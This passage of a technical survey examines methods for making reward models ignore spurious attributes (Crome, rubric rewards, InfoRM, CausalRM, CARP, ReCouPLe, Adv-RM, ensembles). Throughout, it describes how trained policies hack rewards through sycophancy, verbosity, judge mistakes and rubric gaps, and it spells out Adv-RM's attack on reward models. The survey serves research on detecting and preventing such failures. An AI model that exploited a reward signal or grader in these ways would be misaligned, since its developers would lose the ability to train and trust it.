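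One possible reason is that Crome became better at spotting planted errors than natural ones. For factuality, Malik and colleagues told language models to make subtle errors in some of the answers, which is also how the oracle produces degraded answers for Crome. For mathematics and precise instructions, they used only mistakes that models had made by themselves. RewardBench also contains planted errors, since its coding pairs set correct programs against buggy versions. Six domains are too few to establish this explanation, and a rule about the letter "u" may instead be too narrow for the oracle's five attributes to cover. If the explanation is right, the weakness would matter in practice, because a policy in training makes natural mistakes.

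The best reward models score far higher than Crome. In Malik and colleagues' 2025 table, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B ranks first with 84.1%, about 20 points above Crome with a base model of similar size. *Support Vector Rubrics* (June 2026) introduces a judge that works from learned rubrics, but a Skywork model still had the highest average over three general benchmarks. On RewardBench 2, the Skywork model scored 96.7% for safety and 64.1% for precise instructions, while the rubric judge scored 72.4% and 81.9%. Crome scored lower than both, with 66.7% and 31.9%.

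The Skywork model learned from different data, including a preference dataset made specifically for safety, so this gap does not count against Crome's method itself. But nobody has shown what Crome's pairs would add to a reward model that strong. The closest evidence is the experiment with 20,000 Skywork queries, where Crome led RRM by less than 2 points. All of Crome's results come from Srivastava and colleagues. Later work cites the method, including *AMARIS* (2026), which is about rubrics for reinforcement learning, but no independent replication appears to have been published.

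## Can the oracle model's choice of causal attributes be trusted?

Instead of a list of spurious attributes, which nobody can complete, Crome uses a short list of causal attributes that a language model writes. In their June 2025 preprint, Srivastava and colleagues describe these attributes as "identified by querying an oracle LLM". In the conference version, they describe them as attributes that are, "or the oracle deems to be", causally relevant. The second wording is more accurate, because Crome trains the reward model on whatever attributes the oracle lists.

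The oracle makes the list in two steps. It first receives a query and the two answers from a preference pair, then names five attributes and gives them importance weights that add up to 1. In the second step, it names five elements that raise or lower each attribute. For example, a factual mistake lowers accuracy. The prompt for this second step labels one answer as accepted and the other as rejected.

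### Three kinds of error

The oracle can list an attribute that does not make answers better, leave out one that does, or list the right attribute and misjudge what improves it.

The oracle does the most direct harm when it lists a spurious attribute as causal. In the earlier example of ten preference pairs, the five tax questions gave length a weight of ln 4 ≈ 1.39. Suppose the oracle lists thoroughness for these questions, and ten causal pairs then present a padded answer as better than the same answer without padding. The weight on length rises to ln 14 ≈ 2.64, and the reward model's probability that the longer answer is better rises from 0.8 to 0.93. Irrelevant-query neutrals push the weight back down, but they cannot remove a preference that applies only to relevant answers.

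Leaving out a cause is usually less harmful, since the original preference pairs still contain some information about it. But a rewrite can damage the missing attribute and still count as an improvement. Srivastava and colleagues print the lists that two oracles, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma-3-27B, made for a request to write a 100-word article on learning JavaScript. Neither list includes the word limit, unless Gemma's "format" covers it. A rewrite that adds examples, which both oracles list, could run to 200 words and still be labeled the better response.

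A misjudged attribute is the hardest error to notice because the list looks right. The example that Srivastava and colleagues print in full probably contains one.

### One list in detail

The query is for a table of two potential causes of global warming. Gemini gave accuracy a weight of 0.3, completeness 0.25, clarity 0.2, format 0.15 and conciseness 0.1.

Format belongs on this list, and the degraded version of the preferred answer is rightly ranked lower because it turns the table into running text. Another query in the paper asks for a single survey question, and the rejected answer is a numbered list of 14 questions. Srivastava and colleagues treat that answer's formatting as spurious, so giving weight to format would be a mistake for that query.

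The elements that Gemini listed under format are less convincing. One is an introductory sentence that acknowledges the question. The accepted answer opened with such a sentence ("Sure, here is a table...") and the rejected one did not, so Gemini may have mistaken an incidental feature of the accepted answer for a causal attribute. RRM was designed to neutralise artifacts such as stock openings, and Srivastava and colleagues call a polite opening potentially spurious. Yet the rewrite that improves the rejected answer's format makes only two visible changes of substance, adding an opening line and removing a reference to a nonexistent table. Removing the reference is a real improvement, but the pair passed the verification step, and training on it rewards both changes.

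A small weight on conciseness is reasonable for a two-row table, though it would be wrong for a user who wants a detailed explanation. However, Gemini's list of elements that increase conciseness includes omitting essential details. Doing so shortens an answer but doesn't improve it, so a rewrite that followed the list would be a worse answer labeled as the better one. In this case, the verifier correctly rejected the rewrite for conciseness, which had dropped the table's header row. The degraded version, which pads the preferred answer with repetition, passed verification and teaches the reward model something useful about length.

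Gemini probably misjudged clarity. The preferred answer claims that land reflects less sunlight after people clear a forest. Cleared land usually reflects more, because forests are dark, and clearing them warms the planet mainly by releasing carbon dioxide. Gemini counted specific examples as an aid to clarity, so the rewrite with degraded clarity omits this false example and is labelled the worse answer. The label may still be right, since the rewrite also omits a correct explanation of how greenhouse gases trap heat. But the reward model receives a pair in which the preferred answer has an extra false statement.

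The weights Gemini gave the attributes matter less than they appear to, because Crome's loss doesn't use them and the oracle rewrites answers along all five attributes. Before the verifier rejects any, there are therefore as many causal pairs for conciseness as for accuracy, although Gemini gave conciseness a third of the weight.

### Superficial attributes as a control

To test whether the choice of attributes matters, Srivastava and colleagues repeated the augmentation with five fixed attributes that are commonly spurious: emoji, length, formatting, fluency, and active or passive voice. Crome with the oracle's attributes averaged 4.6 points higher on RewardBench. It scored 7.1 points higher on hard chat, 7.4 on safety and 4.6 on reasoning, but 0.7 lower on chat.

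The choice of attributes clearly matters, but some of Crome's gain seems to remain even with a bad list. Subtracting the control's 4.6-point drop from Crome's average leaves about 83.2%, which is 2 points above the ordinary reward model and slightly above RRM. The remaining gain may come from the neutral pairs, or from a language model that improves more than the named attribute when it rewrites an answer.

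The control is also easy to beat, since no competent oracle would list emoji as a cause of quality for most queries. A harder comparison would use a fixed list of sensible attributes, such as accuracy, completeness and clarity. Gemini's lists are often similar to that. In Srivastava and colleagues' table of lists for ten queries, seven include accuracy or correctness and seven include clarity. If a fixed list did as well, Crome would need an oracle only to rewrite the answers, not to choose attributes for each query.

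A fixed list would be wrong in some cases, though. Fluency is one of the control's five superficial attributes, but both oracles list it as causal for a translation from Italian into Polish, where it surely matters.

### What a weaker oracle costs

Srivastava and colleagues also used Gemma-3-27B, a smaller open model, instead of Gemini to list the attributes and rewrite the answers. The reward models are pairwise and start from Gemma-2-9B-IT.

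| Reward model | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.61% | 59.97% |
| RRM | 82.53% | 64.68% |
| Crome, Gemma as oracle | 85.15% | 67.90% |
| Crome, Gemini as oracle | 87.84% | 73.07% |

Crome still beats RRM with the weaker oracle, but its lead falls from 5.3 to 2.6 points on RewardBench and from 8.4 to 3.2 on reWordBench. On the swapped maths formats, which gave the best evidence that Crome reduces dependence on unnamed attributes, the lead falls from 24.5 to 8.3 points. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that the gains come from the causal framework and will grow as oracles improve. On all three tests, though, at least half of Crome's lead depends on having the better oracle.

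The experiment changed the oracle for both listing attributes and writing the rewrites, so it can't separate the effect of bad lists from that of bad rewrites. Comparing the lists suggests that the rewrites may matter more. Across 50 random queries, Gemini's and Gemma's lists of five shared an average of 3.72 attributes by GPT-5.1's count and 3.52 by Gemini 3 Pro's. Together, the two lists contain about 6.3 to 6.5 different attributes per query. If all of these are causes, a list of five is incomplete for the average query. If some are not, at least one oracle has listed a spurious attribute.

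Agreement between two oracles is weak evidence that they are right, because they may share a bias. One of the printed queries asks whether a conclusion follows from a description of a baby in pink clothes, and both answers in the preference pair say it is impossible to tell. Both oracles list confidence as a cause of quality for this query. "Confidence" may mean expressing the right degree of certainty. If it means a confident tone, both oracles listed the attribute that made Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers overlook factual errors.

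### Crome against its own oracle

If Crome only copied the oracle's preferences, a developer could ask the oracle to compare answers instead of training a reward model. Srivastava and colleagues therefore tested both oracles as judges on RewardBench.

| Category | Gemini as judge | Crome with Gemini | Gemma as judge | Crome with Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.58 | 97.49 | 93.85 | 97.21 |
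| Hard chat | 69.08 | 72.70 | 66.45 | 68.75 |
| Safety | 86.28 | 86.96 | 86.08 | 83.51 |
| Reasoning | 90.91 | 94.55 | 85.45 | 91.13 |
| Average | 84.96 | 87.90 | 82.96 | 85.20 |

Crome outscores its oracle by 2.9 points when the oracle is Gemini and by 2.2 when it is Gemma. On safety, however, it leads Gemini by only 0.7 points and trails Gemma by 2.6. Most of the safety gain over ordinary training may therefore come from the oracles' existing knowledge of harmful requests.

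Srivastava and colleagues regard the result as proof that Crome does more than pass on the oracle's preferences. But the reward model also learned from the original preference pairs, which the oracle did not use when it acted as a judge. A model that combines both sources can outperform either one without correcting the oracle's errors. A more direct test would be to have the oracle label the training pairs without using any attributes, then train a reward model on those labels.

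The oracles also judged without rubrics or special instructions, and rubrics can change a judge's accuracy a lot. *OpenRubrics*, by Liu, Xu and colleagues, reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite averaged 64.9% over ten scores from eight benchmarks when it judged directly and 71.3% with rubrics that GPT-4.1 mini had written. With the rubrics, its accuracy rose from 13.2% to 42.5% on precise instructions but fell from 89.6% to 79.6% on RewardBench's chat category. So it is unclear whether Crome would still beat an oracle that judged with its own list of causal attributes.

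### How model-written lists compare with human ones

A more direct way to assess an oracle's lists is to compare them with lists that people write. *RubricBench* (2026) did this by changing only the source of the judge's rubric. The best judges chose the right answer in just under 60% of cases with model-written rubrics, and accuracy rose to about 85% with human-written ones.

The gap of more than 25 points comes from the lists, which must have contained the wrong criteria or missed important ones. The remaining 15% of mistakes occurred even with human lists, so they come from misapplied criteria or doubtful labels. For these judges, at least, choosing the criteria was a bigger problem than applying them.

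Judges with model-written rubrics were right in only 25% to 30% of safety cases, far below chance. Human rubrics, which spelled out when to refuse, raised accuracy to over 90%. Crome did well on safety in RewardBench, so its oracle cannot have failed this badly on safety. Srivastava and colleagues may have given it extra help, since they title one of their rewriting prompts "Non-Safety", which suggests that safety queries had their own prompt.

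Crome's oracle also has an advantage over the models in such comparisons. In the baseline for self-generated rubrics in *Support Vector Rubrics*, the judge writes four to seven criteria after reading only the query. Crome's oracle sees two answers and which one won, which should help it find criteria that distinguish them. But it may also pick up incidental features of the winner, such as its opening sentence.

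Generated lists also tend to be vague. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that models without examples produced sensible but generic criteria that agreed only moderately with human ones. Showing them rubrics for similar queries helped. Training them to imitate human rubrics brought their wording closer to those rubrics but helped judges less, so a list that resembles an expert's may still be less useful.

### Biases in applying the list

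Even with a good list, Crome's oracle has to recognise which elements an answer contains, and a verifier has to decide whether the rewrite changed the intended attribute. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) measured how well models make such decisions, using 2,593 criteria for research reports. Agreement between model judges and people had a macro F1 score of 0.72 to 0.76, where 1 is perfect and "met" and "not met" count equally. The best agreement between people was at least 0.12 higher. When judges could also mark a criterion as partly met, agreement fell by about 0.2.

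Model judges can also miss differences that experts notice. *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (2025) compared several systems that plan lessons. A model judge gave all of them nearly full marks on several criteria, and its total scores differed by less than 7% of the scale. Teachers' comments distinguished the systems more clearly, although their numerical ratings were also inconclusive. A verifier with the same weakness would pass rewrites that change very little.

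According to *Xpertbench* (2026), criteria written by AI bring a further risk of self-enhancement bias, where a judge rewards a style like its own. Crome has some protection against this because the oracle, Gemini, improves the rejected answer along five attributes and degrades the preferred answer along the same five. Its own text therefore wins in one half of the causal pairs and loses in the other, so before the verifier rejects any pairs, preferring Gemini's style does not help the reward model fit these pairs. This balance does not protect against errors in the list of attributes, since a spurious attribute is rewarded in both halves. If the oracle wrongly lists an opening line as causal, for example, the answer with that line wins whether the oracle added the line to one answer or removed it from the other.

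### Checking a list against the labels

Liu, Xu and colleagues add a check that Crome lacks. They give a language model a query with its ranked answers and ask it for a rubric made up of hard rules, which the query states, and principles, which cover qualities such as sound reasoning. The same model then uses the rubric to judge each pair of answers. They keep the rubric only if at least half of these verdicts match the labels, and they discard any pair the model judged wrongly. If there are only two answers, the single verdict has to match.

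Such a filter removes rubrics that favor the wrong response, including many that misjudge a sound attribute. Srivastava and colleagues report reviewing the oracle's list for coherence, but the verification prompts they publish check only the rewrites. Adding the filter to Crome would take little work because the preference pairs already exist.

The filter cannot detect a spurious attribute that agrees with the label. In the ten-pair example, a rubric that favours the longer answer matches the label on eight pairs, so the filter would keep it for those eight queries, but would keep one that favours the shorter answer for only two. The filter also rejects good rubrics when the label is wrong. If labellers preferred a confident wrong answer to a cautious correct one, the filter would remove a rubric that rewards accuracy.

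Liu, Xu and colleagues used open reward models rather than people to rank the answers to the scientific and medical queries, so their rubrics may capture those models' biases. They acknowledge that the rubrics may reflect biases in the underlying models and data.

Their 8-billion-parameter reward model, trained on the filtered rubrics, averaged 70.1% over the same ten scores. Its base model scored 57.7% when it wrote rubrics and judged answers without this training. Rubrics can evidently be improved a good deal, although part of the 12.4-point gain comes from training the judge.

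### When the list is the reward

Crome uses its list only to make training data. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use the list as the reward itself. A judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the policy receives the weighted share of criteria met:

R = Σ w_k s_k / Σ w_k

where w_k is the weight of criterion k and s_k is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Checking a mathematics answer against the known solution is the special case with a single criterion. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), developers also add rubrics to such checks, because a correct final answer can rest on poor reasoning.

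With Gemini's weights for the global warming query, an inaccurate answer that meets the other four criteria would score 0.7, while an accurate answer that is incomplete and has the wrong format would score 0.6. Qualities not on the list would add nothing to the score.

Policies learn to exploit these gaps. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two ways this happens. A policy can get credit for criteria it has not met because the judge makes mistakes, or it can meet the listed criteria while its answers become less factually precise, relevant and concise. A stronger judge reduces the first problem but cannot supply criteria missing from the rubric. In the experiments, the trained policy beat the original when strong judges used the rubric, but lost when judges of the same class compared the answers without it.

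*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks the judge's mistakes during training. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same answers. The share of criteria that only the training judge marks as met shows how much undeserved credit the policy receives. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), *Rubric Dropout* proposes leaving out a random part of the rubric at every step so that the policy never optimises the same list twice. *RubricArmor* instead repairs defects in the rubric before training begins.

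Some of the exploits involve familiar spurious attributes. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions sycophancy, self-praise and verbosity, and introduces a testbed that plants biases in the judge to study how policies learn to exploit them. Listing what matters does not keep spurious attributes out of the reward if the judge applying the list responds to them.

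Crome is less vulnerable to omissions than a direct rubric reward, because its reward model also learns from the original preference pairs, which can teach it causes that the oracle omitted. However, a bad criterion is harder to remove from Crome. A developer can read a rubric and delete the criterion, but Crome's reward model must be retrained because the criterion's influence is spread over its weights.

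### Is it easier to name what matters?

The main defence of Crome's approach is that the few attributes that make an answer good are easier to list than all the spurious ones. If a developer tries to list the spurious attributes and misses one, the policy can exploit it to gain reward. Missing a causal attribute is less serious, because the developer still has the original pairs and the neutral pairs do not depend on the list. A list of five causal attributes is also short enough for a person to check.

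The results with human rubrics support this defence, since people can evidently write lists that let a judge choose the right answer most of the time. But the lists are not always short. *Xpertbench* uses 15 to 40 weighted checkpoints for each professional task. Crome uses only five attributes, with five elements for each, because it gives them broad names. "Accuracy" covers every possible factual error, so the list is hardly incomplete, but the oracle then has to find the errors itself. In the global warming example, it listed accuracy and still left the false claim about forests in the winning answer. Narrow criteria are easier to apply, but a developer needs many more of them, and policies exploit the ones that are missing. With broad names, some of the errors that omissions would have caused come from the oracle's misjudgements instead.

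The defence also does not cover spurious attributes that the oracle mistakes for causes. The oracle can keep an opening sentence or a confident tone off the list only if it recognises that the attribute is spurious, and Crome was meant to work without that kind of knowledge. This is still easier than thinking of every spurious attribute in advance, because the oracle judges only a few candidates for each query. How often it succeeds is unknown, because Srivastava and colleagues compared the two oracles' lists with each other but not with lists written by people.

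## Which other training methods need no list of spurious attributes?

Crome depends on an oracle model to name what makes an answer better. Other methods use neither an oracle nor a list of spurious attributes, but each still needs another signal of what the reward model should ignore. Some use the preference labels or the query. Others use the reasons people give for their choices, an automated search for bad answers with high scores, or disagreement between several reward models.

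### Keeping only what predicts the label

A reward model converts a query and an answer into a long vector of numbers and computes the score from it. Much of that vector has nothing to do with quality. *InfoRM* (2024) introduced the information bottleneck to reward modelling, which makes the model compute the score from a compressed description Z instead. Training maximises

I(Z; label) − β · I(Z; text)

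where I is mutual information, measured in bits, and β is the price of storing one bit about the text. In practice, the Bradley–Terry loss stands in for the first term, and a KL penalty that pulls Z towards random noise stands in for the second.

The bottleneck should remove details memorised from individual pairs. It is less suited to removing attributes that accompany preferred answers, because those help predict the label. Suppose length agrees with the label in 80% of pairs, and a real cause of quality, such as using the right units, agrees with it in 70%. Length then carries 0.28 bits of information about the label, and the cause carries 0.12. If each takes one bit to store, any β between 0.12 and 0.28 keeps length and drops the cause.

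Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, found a second use for Z. In experiments with four language models and 15 datasets, they compared the policy's answers before and after reinforcement learning. The answers that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking lay far from the original policy's answers, as measured by

D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of Z over the original policy's answers. If Z is normally distributed there, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, so a developer can flag every answer whose distance would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. When the share of flagged answers rises, it is time to stop training. Miao and colleagues also penalise large distances during reinforcement learning.

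This test doesn't require knowing which attribute the policy is exploiting. But it might flag a new and better kind of answer for being far from the old ones, and it might miss a policy that writes its longest answers more often, since those can be close to the old ones.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) relies on sparsity instead. It lets only a few factors be active for each answer, and adds a sparsity constraint across the whole dataset that is meant to reduce the weight of systematic biases. A strong bias could survive this as well. In the synthetic test of general-purpose penalties described earlier, the penalty that favoured using few features put all the weight on the shortcut.

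### Two channels inside the model

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* extends the bottleneck with a second channel. Its reward model, CausalRM, converts the vector h into a causal part z_c of 128 numbers and a non-causal part z_n of 512. Only z_c affects the score. Training minimises

L_pref + 0.001 · KL_c + 0.001 · KL_n + 0.001 · L_rec − 0.05 · L_adv

L_pref is the Bradley–Terry loss, and the two KL terms compress the two parts. L_rec is the error in reconstructing h from both parts, which keeps the model from discarding information. L_adv is the loss of a second predictor, which is trained to predict the label from z_n while the rest of the network is trained to make it fail.

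This model has only the labels to separate the causal part from the rest, which is a problem for an attribute like length in the earlier ten-pair example, which is spurious but predicts the label. If z_n contained length, the second predictor could use it, so the adversarial term pushes length out of z_n. The reconstruction term requires the model to store length somewhere, and the preference loss can use it in z_c. In theory, the objective therefore moves length into z_c, the part that determines the score. Only KL_c counteracts this, but like any bottleneck, it leaves in whatever best predicts the label.

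The paper proves that the true causes are identifiable, meaning that z_c could be converted into them and back without loss. The proof assumes data from several environments in which the spurious attributes vary enough, and a z_c that has the same distribution in all of them and contains everything needed to predict the reward. Invariant risk minimisation needs much the same conditions. But the training algorithm receives a single preference dataset, and no term in the loss compares environments. The theorem therefore doesn't show that CausalRM finds the causes, and the paper calls recovering them from preference data alone an open challenge.

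Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) claim a stronger result in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*. They assume that spurious and non-spurious hidden variables generate the text, and report that the non-spurious ones are identifiable even when the developer has no proxy measurement for the spurious ones. Any such guarantee needs assumptions about how the text arises, because different causes can otherwise produce identical data, as in the example from Lin and colleagues.

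CausalRM performs better in experiments than one would expect from its objective. The table compares it with InfoRM, GoalRM and an ordinary reward model. GoalRM learns its representation by contrasting preferred and rejected answers.

| Reward model | Accuracy with a planted phrase | Score falls when the final answer is made wrong | Policy's accuracy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.2% | 65.0% | 67.8% |
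| GoalRM | 62.2% | 70.1% | 72.5% |
| InfoRM | 66.8% | 29.1% | 48.0% |
| CausalRM | 70.6% | 86.1% | 74.0% |

The first test used dialogue data, with "Sure, here is the response:" added to 80% of the preferred training answers and 20% of the rejected ones. In the test data, the phrase was added at random. CausalRM was 1.7 points less accurate than the same model trained on clean data, while the ordinary model lost 11.4 points. ODIN and the penalty of Wang and colleagues reached 66.7% and 67.1% accuracy, although both need the developer to specify the attribute.

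The other two tests used mathematics. Replacing a correct final answer with a wrong one lowered CausalRM's score in 86.1% of cases, so the model was still sensitive to correctness. The last column gives the policies' accuracy on two sets of problems, on which the starting policy scored 66.9%. The policy trained with InfoRM often left out the boxed final answer that the grader looks for, so its accuracy collapsed partly because of formatting. The comparison also seems to have omitted the distance penalty that Miao and colleagues designed to prevent such drift.

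It is unclear which part of CausalRM made it resist the planted phrase. Removing the adversarial term lowered accuracy on that test by 3.3 points. Removing the KL penalty on z_n lowered accuracy by 6.7 points, but removing the one on z_c lowered it by only 0.5, even though that penalty is the only term that should keep the phrase out of the score. Removing both penalties lowered accuracy to 46.0%, which is below chance.

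The paper attributes a 3.8-point gain over a one-part version to the split into two parts. But the one-part version has exactly the same accuracy as InfoRM on every reported test, so the two are presumably the same model. InfoRM's KL weight was 0.1 and CausalRM's was 0.001, so some of the gain may come from CausalRM's weaker compression.

CausalRM is at least cheap to try. Training took 6.5 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 6.2 hours for the ordinary model.

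### Recovering the query from the answer

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, take their signal from the query instead of the labels. Their method, CARP, is based on the idea that it should be possible to infer the query from an answer that addresses it. Padding and flattery fit almost any query, so they should be little help in inferring the right one.

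To measure this, Lu and colleagues collected 20,000 queries with four answers each. A sparse autoencoder, a network that describes a language model's internal state by a small number of active features, converts each answer into a vector u with 192 active features. A linear decoder then predicts the vector x that a language model computes for the query. The error is

s = ‖L·u + b − x‖²

where L and b are the decoder's weights. Since four answers in different styles belong to the same query, the decoder has little reason to use their style. When Lu and colleagues rewrote good answers to be longer or more sycophantic, the original had the lower error in 87.7% of cases. A decoder trained on 80,000 queries with one answer each managed 83.3%, so the variety of answers to each query mattered more than the number of queries.

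The reward model then learns from the loss

−ln σ((r_better − r_worse) + k · (s_better − s_worse))

where k is a constant. The sum r + k·s has to predict the labels, so r itself becomes roughly the ordinary score minus k·s. An answer loses reward if the query is hard to recover from it.

The term also makes the model learn more from pairs where the preference agrees with the decoder and less from pairs where the two conflict. Suppose the better answer scores 1 point higher. In ordinary training, the gradient that widens this gap has a size of 0.27. If the better answer also has the lower error, by enough to make the second term −1, the gradient grows to 0.50. If it has the higher error by the same amount, the gradient shrinks to 0.12.

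Lu and colleagues prove that s is nearly independent of spurious attributes, assuming those attributes are independent of the query, but many attributes do depend on the query. If requests for advice usually receive bulleted answers, bullet points are a clue to the query, and the decoder can use them. s also carries no information about correctness. The preferred answer had a lower error than the rejected one in only 48.7% of cases, about the same as guessing. Lu and colleagues take this as evidence that s adds something the labels lack, but they acknowledge that it can favour an answer that is on topic but wrong.

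CARP raised the average score across the four RewardBench categories from 83.1% to 85.4% for a scalar reward model built on Gemma-2-9B-IT. RRM, which borrows answers from other queries, reached 84.4%. CARP gained 5.5 points in hard chat and 7.0 in reasoning. With a smaller base model, CARP led RRM by 1.1 points on the average over the four categories but trailed it by 1.0 on the average over all pairs.

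CARP had a much larger effect on length bias. Given two rewrites of an answer with the same content, the ordinary model chose the shorter one in 24.6% of cases and CARP in 48.0%, close to the 50% expected without length bias. CARP also chose an answer that stayed on topic over a longer one that drifted off topic in 64.2% of cases, compared with 50.0% for the ordinary model. In best-of-8 selection, however, the length-controlled win rate rose only from 48.3% to 49.9%.

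The method is weak on safety because a good refusal often departs from what the query asks for. Lu and colleagues turn off the extra term for the pairs where the preferred answer's error exceeds the rejected answer's by more than a threshold, about 7% of the training pairs. Accuracy on safety still fell from 89.7% to 88.2%.

### Asking people for their reasons

A person who prefers one answer to another usually knows at least part of the reason. ReCouPLe, the method introduced in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), uses such reasons directly. It has been tested only in simulated robot manipulation, where each preference pair consists of two recorded movements. Programs generated both the preferences and the reasons.

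A typical reason is "the cube is larger". A frozen language model converts it into a vector ψ and the description of the task into a vector θ. A trainable network converts each movement into a vector φ, whose score is φ·θ. ReCouPLe splits φ into a part along the reason and a remainder:

φ_reason = (φ·ψ / |ψ|²) ψ

φ_rest = φ − φ_reason

The score then splits into r_reason and r_rest. The Bradley–Terry loss applies to r_reason alone, so the stated reason has to account for the preference. In the strict version, a second loss, (r_rest(A) − r_rest(B))², pushes the two movements' r_rest scores towards equality. If movement A scores 3 for the reason and 2 for the rest, and movement B scores 1 and 0, the second loss is 4, and training pushes the 2-point gap in r_rest towards zero. A looser version only encourages a larger gap in r_reason than in r_rest. In both versions, a further term keeps r_reason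 from making up the whole score.

In the main test, a robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. The larger cube was always red in some training tasks and always blue in others, and the test swapped the colours. Other tests used camera images, or gave preferred and rejected movements different background colours. The table shows how often each reward model ranked two movements correctly.

| Test with swapped colours | Ordinary, one task | Ordinary, several tasks | ReCouPLe, strict | ReCouPLe, looser |
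|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick larger cube, two training tasks | 54.0% | 60.0% | 82.0% | 63.3% |
| Place larger cube, two training tasks | 83.0% | 82.0% | 94.0% | 80.7% |
| Pick larger cube from images, four tasks | 16.7% | 53.3% | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| Push, background colour | 23.3% | 36.7% | 71.3% | 79.3% |
| Push past a wall, background colour | 11.3% | 22.7% | 76.0% | 90.0% |

Accuracies far below 50% mean the ordinary models were following the colour. The strict version did best when one reason explained every preference. The looser version was better in the tests with background colours, where reasons varied, because two movements could differ legitimately in ways the stated reason did not cover.

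A reason only partly determines which feature the model links to it, because ψ is just a direction and the trainable network learns what to represent along it. If the larger cube were red in every training pair, the network could represent redness along the direction for "larger" and still satisfy every loss. ReCouPLe could rule this out because tasks with opposite colours shared the same reason. The tasks therefore served the same purpose as environments in invariant risk minimisation, and the reason indicated to the model what they had in common.

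Reasons are expensive to collect, but the method may not need many. With reasons for a quarter of the pairs, the strict version was still 78.3% accurate on the picking test with swapped colours. Replacing the single wording with 16 paraphrases raised its accuracy on the same test from 82.0% to 86.7%.

Human reasons for preferring a chatbot's answer would be harder to use. People often prefer an answer for several reasons at once, which would favour the looser version. They can also be wrong about their reasons. The crowdworkers in the study by Hosking and colleagues overlooked errors in confidently worded answers, and many of them might have said they preferred those answers for their accuracy. If so, ReCouPLe would learn to associate "accurate" with a confident tone. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real reasons may be noisy or costly, and they have not tested the method on reasons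 given by people.

### Searching for failures

Developers can also look for the spurious attributes that a finished reward model rewards. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* does this with Adv-RM, which trains a policy to write bad answers that the reward model scores highly. Nobody labels these answers as bad, so Adv-RM uses a second reward model as a check. The policy receives

- R1 − λ·R2 if R1 is above the original policy's average score for the query
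- R1 − C otherwise

R1 is the score from the reward model under attack, R2 is the score from the second model, and λ is usually above 1. C is a constant large enough to make the second case always worse. With λ = 1.5, an answer that scores 2 on the first model and −2 on the second gets a reward of 5, while a good answer that scores 2 on both gets −1, so training doesn't push the policy toward good answers.

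Adv-RM keeps the answers on which the two models disagree unusually strongly, pairs each with an ordinary answer to the same query, and labels the ordinary one as better. It adds about 1,000 such pairs to the original data and trains a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded.

In a test that used a gold reward model as a stand-in for true quality, Adv-RM found successful attacks for all 128 test queries. A policy trained against the reward model in the ordinary way, for three times the best number of steps, succeeded on 7.6%. Adv-RM succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading open reward models. The attacks included answers with no punctuation or with random text in the middle, which few developers would have thought to list as spurious attributes. The paper also reports that policies could train against the improved reward models for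 three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared.

The search can find only failures that the second model does not share. If both models give a padded answer a score of 2, that answer gets a reward of −1, the same as a good answer, and the policy learns to avoid it. The labels also depend on the second model, so if it scores an unusual but good answer too low, Adv-RM adds that answer to the training data as a bad one.

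*RewardExplainer* (2026) describes the biases instead of only giving examples. It generates possible explanations for a reward model's preference in each pair, filters them with counterfactual tests and groups those that remain. It identified six candidate biases from 50 pairs. Fine-tuning three reward models against these biases improved all three on two tests of bias and largely preserved their performance on a general test. But a sample this small is likely to miss rare attributes.

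*UNMASK* (2026), designed for text classifiers, searches the data rather than the reward model for simple textual features that predict the label. On RewardBench 2 data, it found two familiar patterns without being told what to look for. In the ties domain, answers above certain lengths had twice the odds of being correct. In the safety domain, apologetic refusals had 161 times the odds of being correct.

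The second finding shows why a developer still has to judge which features a reward model should ignore. Refusing a harmful request is often the right response, so training a reward model to ignore refusals would make it less safe, but a developer might reasonably want it to ignore the apology. The search can also find only features it can express. In the precise-instructions domain, none of 95 candidate features passed the statistical tests, which could mean either that there was no shortcut or that *UNMASK* could not describe it.

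These searches identify previously unknown attributes, so developers can then use the methods that require a list. The difficulties of those methods still apply, including the overcorrection that Bharadwaj and colleagues observed. Developers also have to repeat the search after retraining, since the retrained reward model may have new biases.

### Disagreement among reward models

The simplest way to use several reward models is to average their scores. If one model overrates answers with emojis and the others do not, averaging shrinks the error. A more cautious method also subtracts a penalty when the models disagree, so an answer needs high scores from all of them to earn a high reward.

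How much averaging helps depends on how similar the errors are. Suppose the errors of n models each have variance V and a correlation of ρ with one another. The error of their average has variance

V · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With ρ = 0.5, five models reduce the variance to 0.6V, and a hundred reduce it only to 0.505V. In the ten-pair example, every model trained on the same data learns a weight of ln 4 on length, so their average has the same weight. The models also agree on the tax questions, so penalizing disagreement would not help.

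In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found that a policy trained against one reward model did not necessarily improve according to another trained on the same data, so single models make some errors that others don't share. Ensembles reduced overoptimisation, and they worked better when their members started from separately pretrained language models than when they differed only in fine-tuning. But some forms of reward hacking remained because all the members made similar errors.

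*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) separates errors specific to one judge, which averaging cancels, from errors that all judges share. A shared error is harmless if it adds the same amount to the score of every answer to a query, because the ranking stays the same. But a policy can still exploit a shared error that depends on the answer, such as a bias towards length, and disagreement between the judges does not reveal it.

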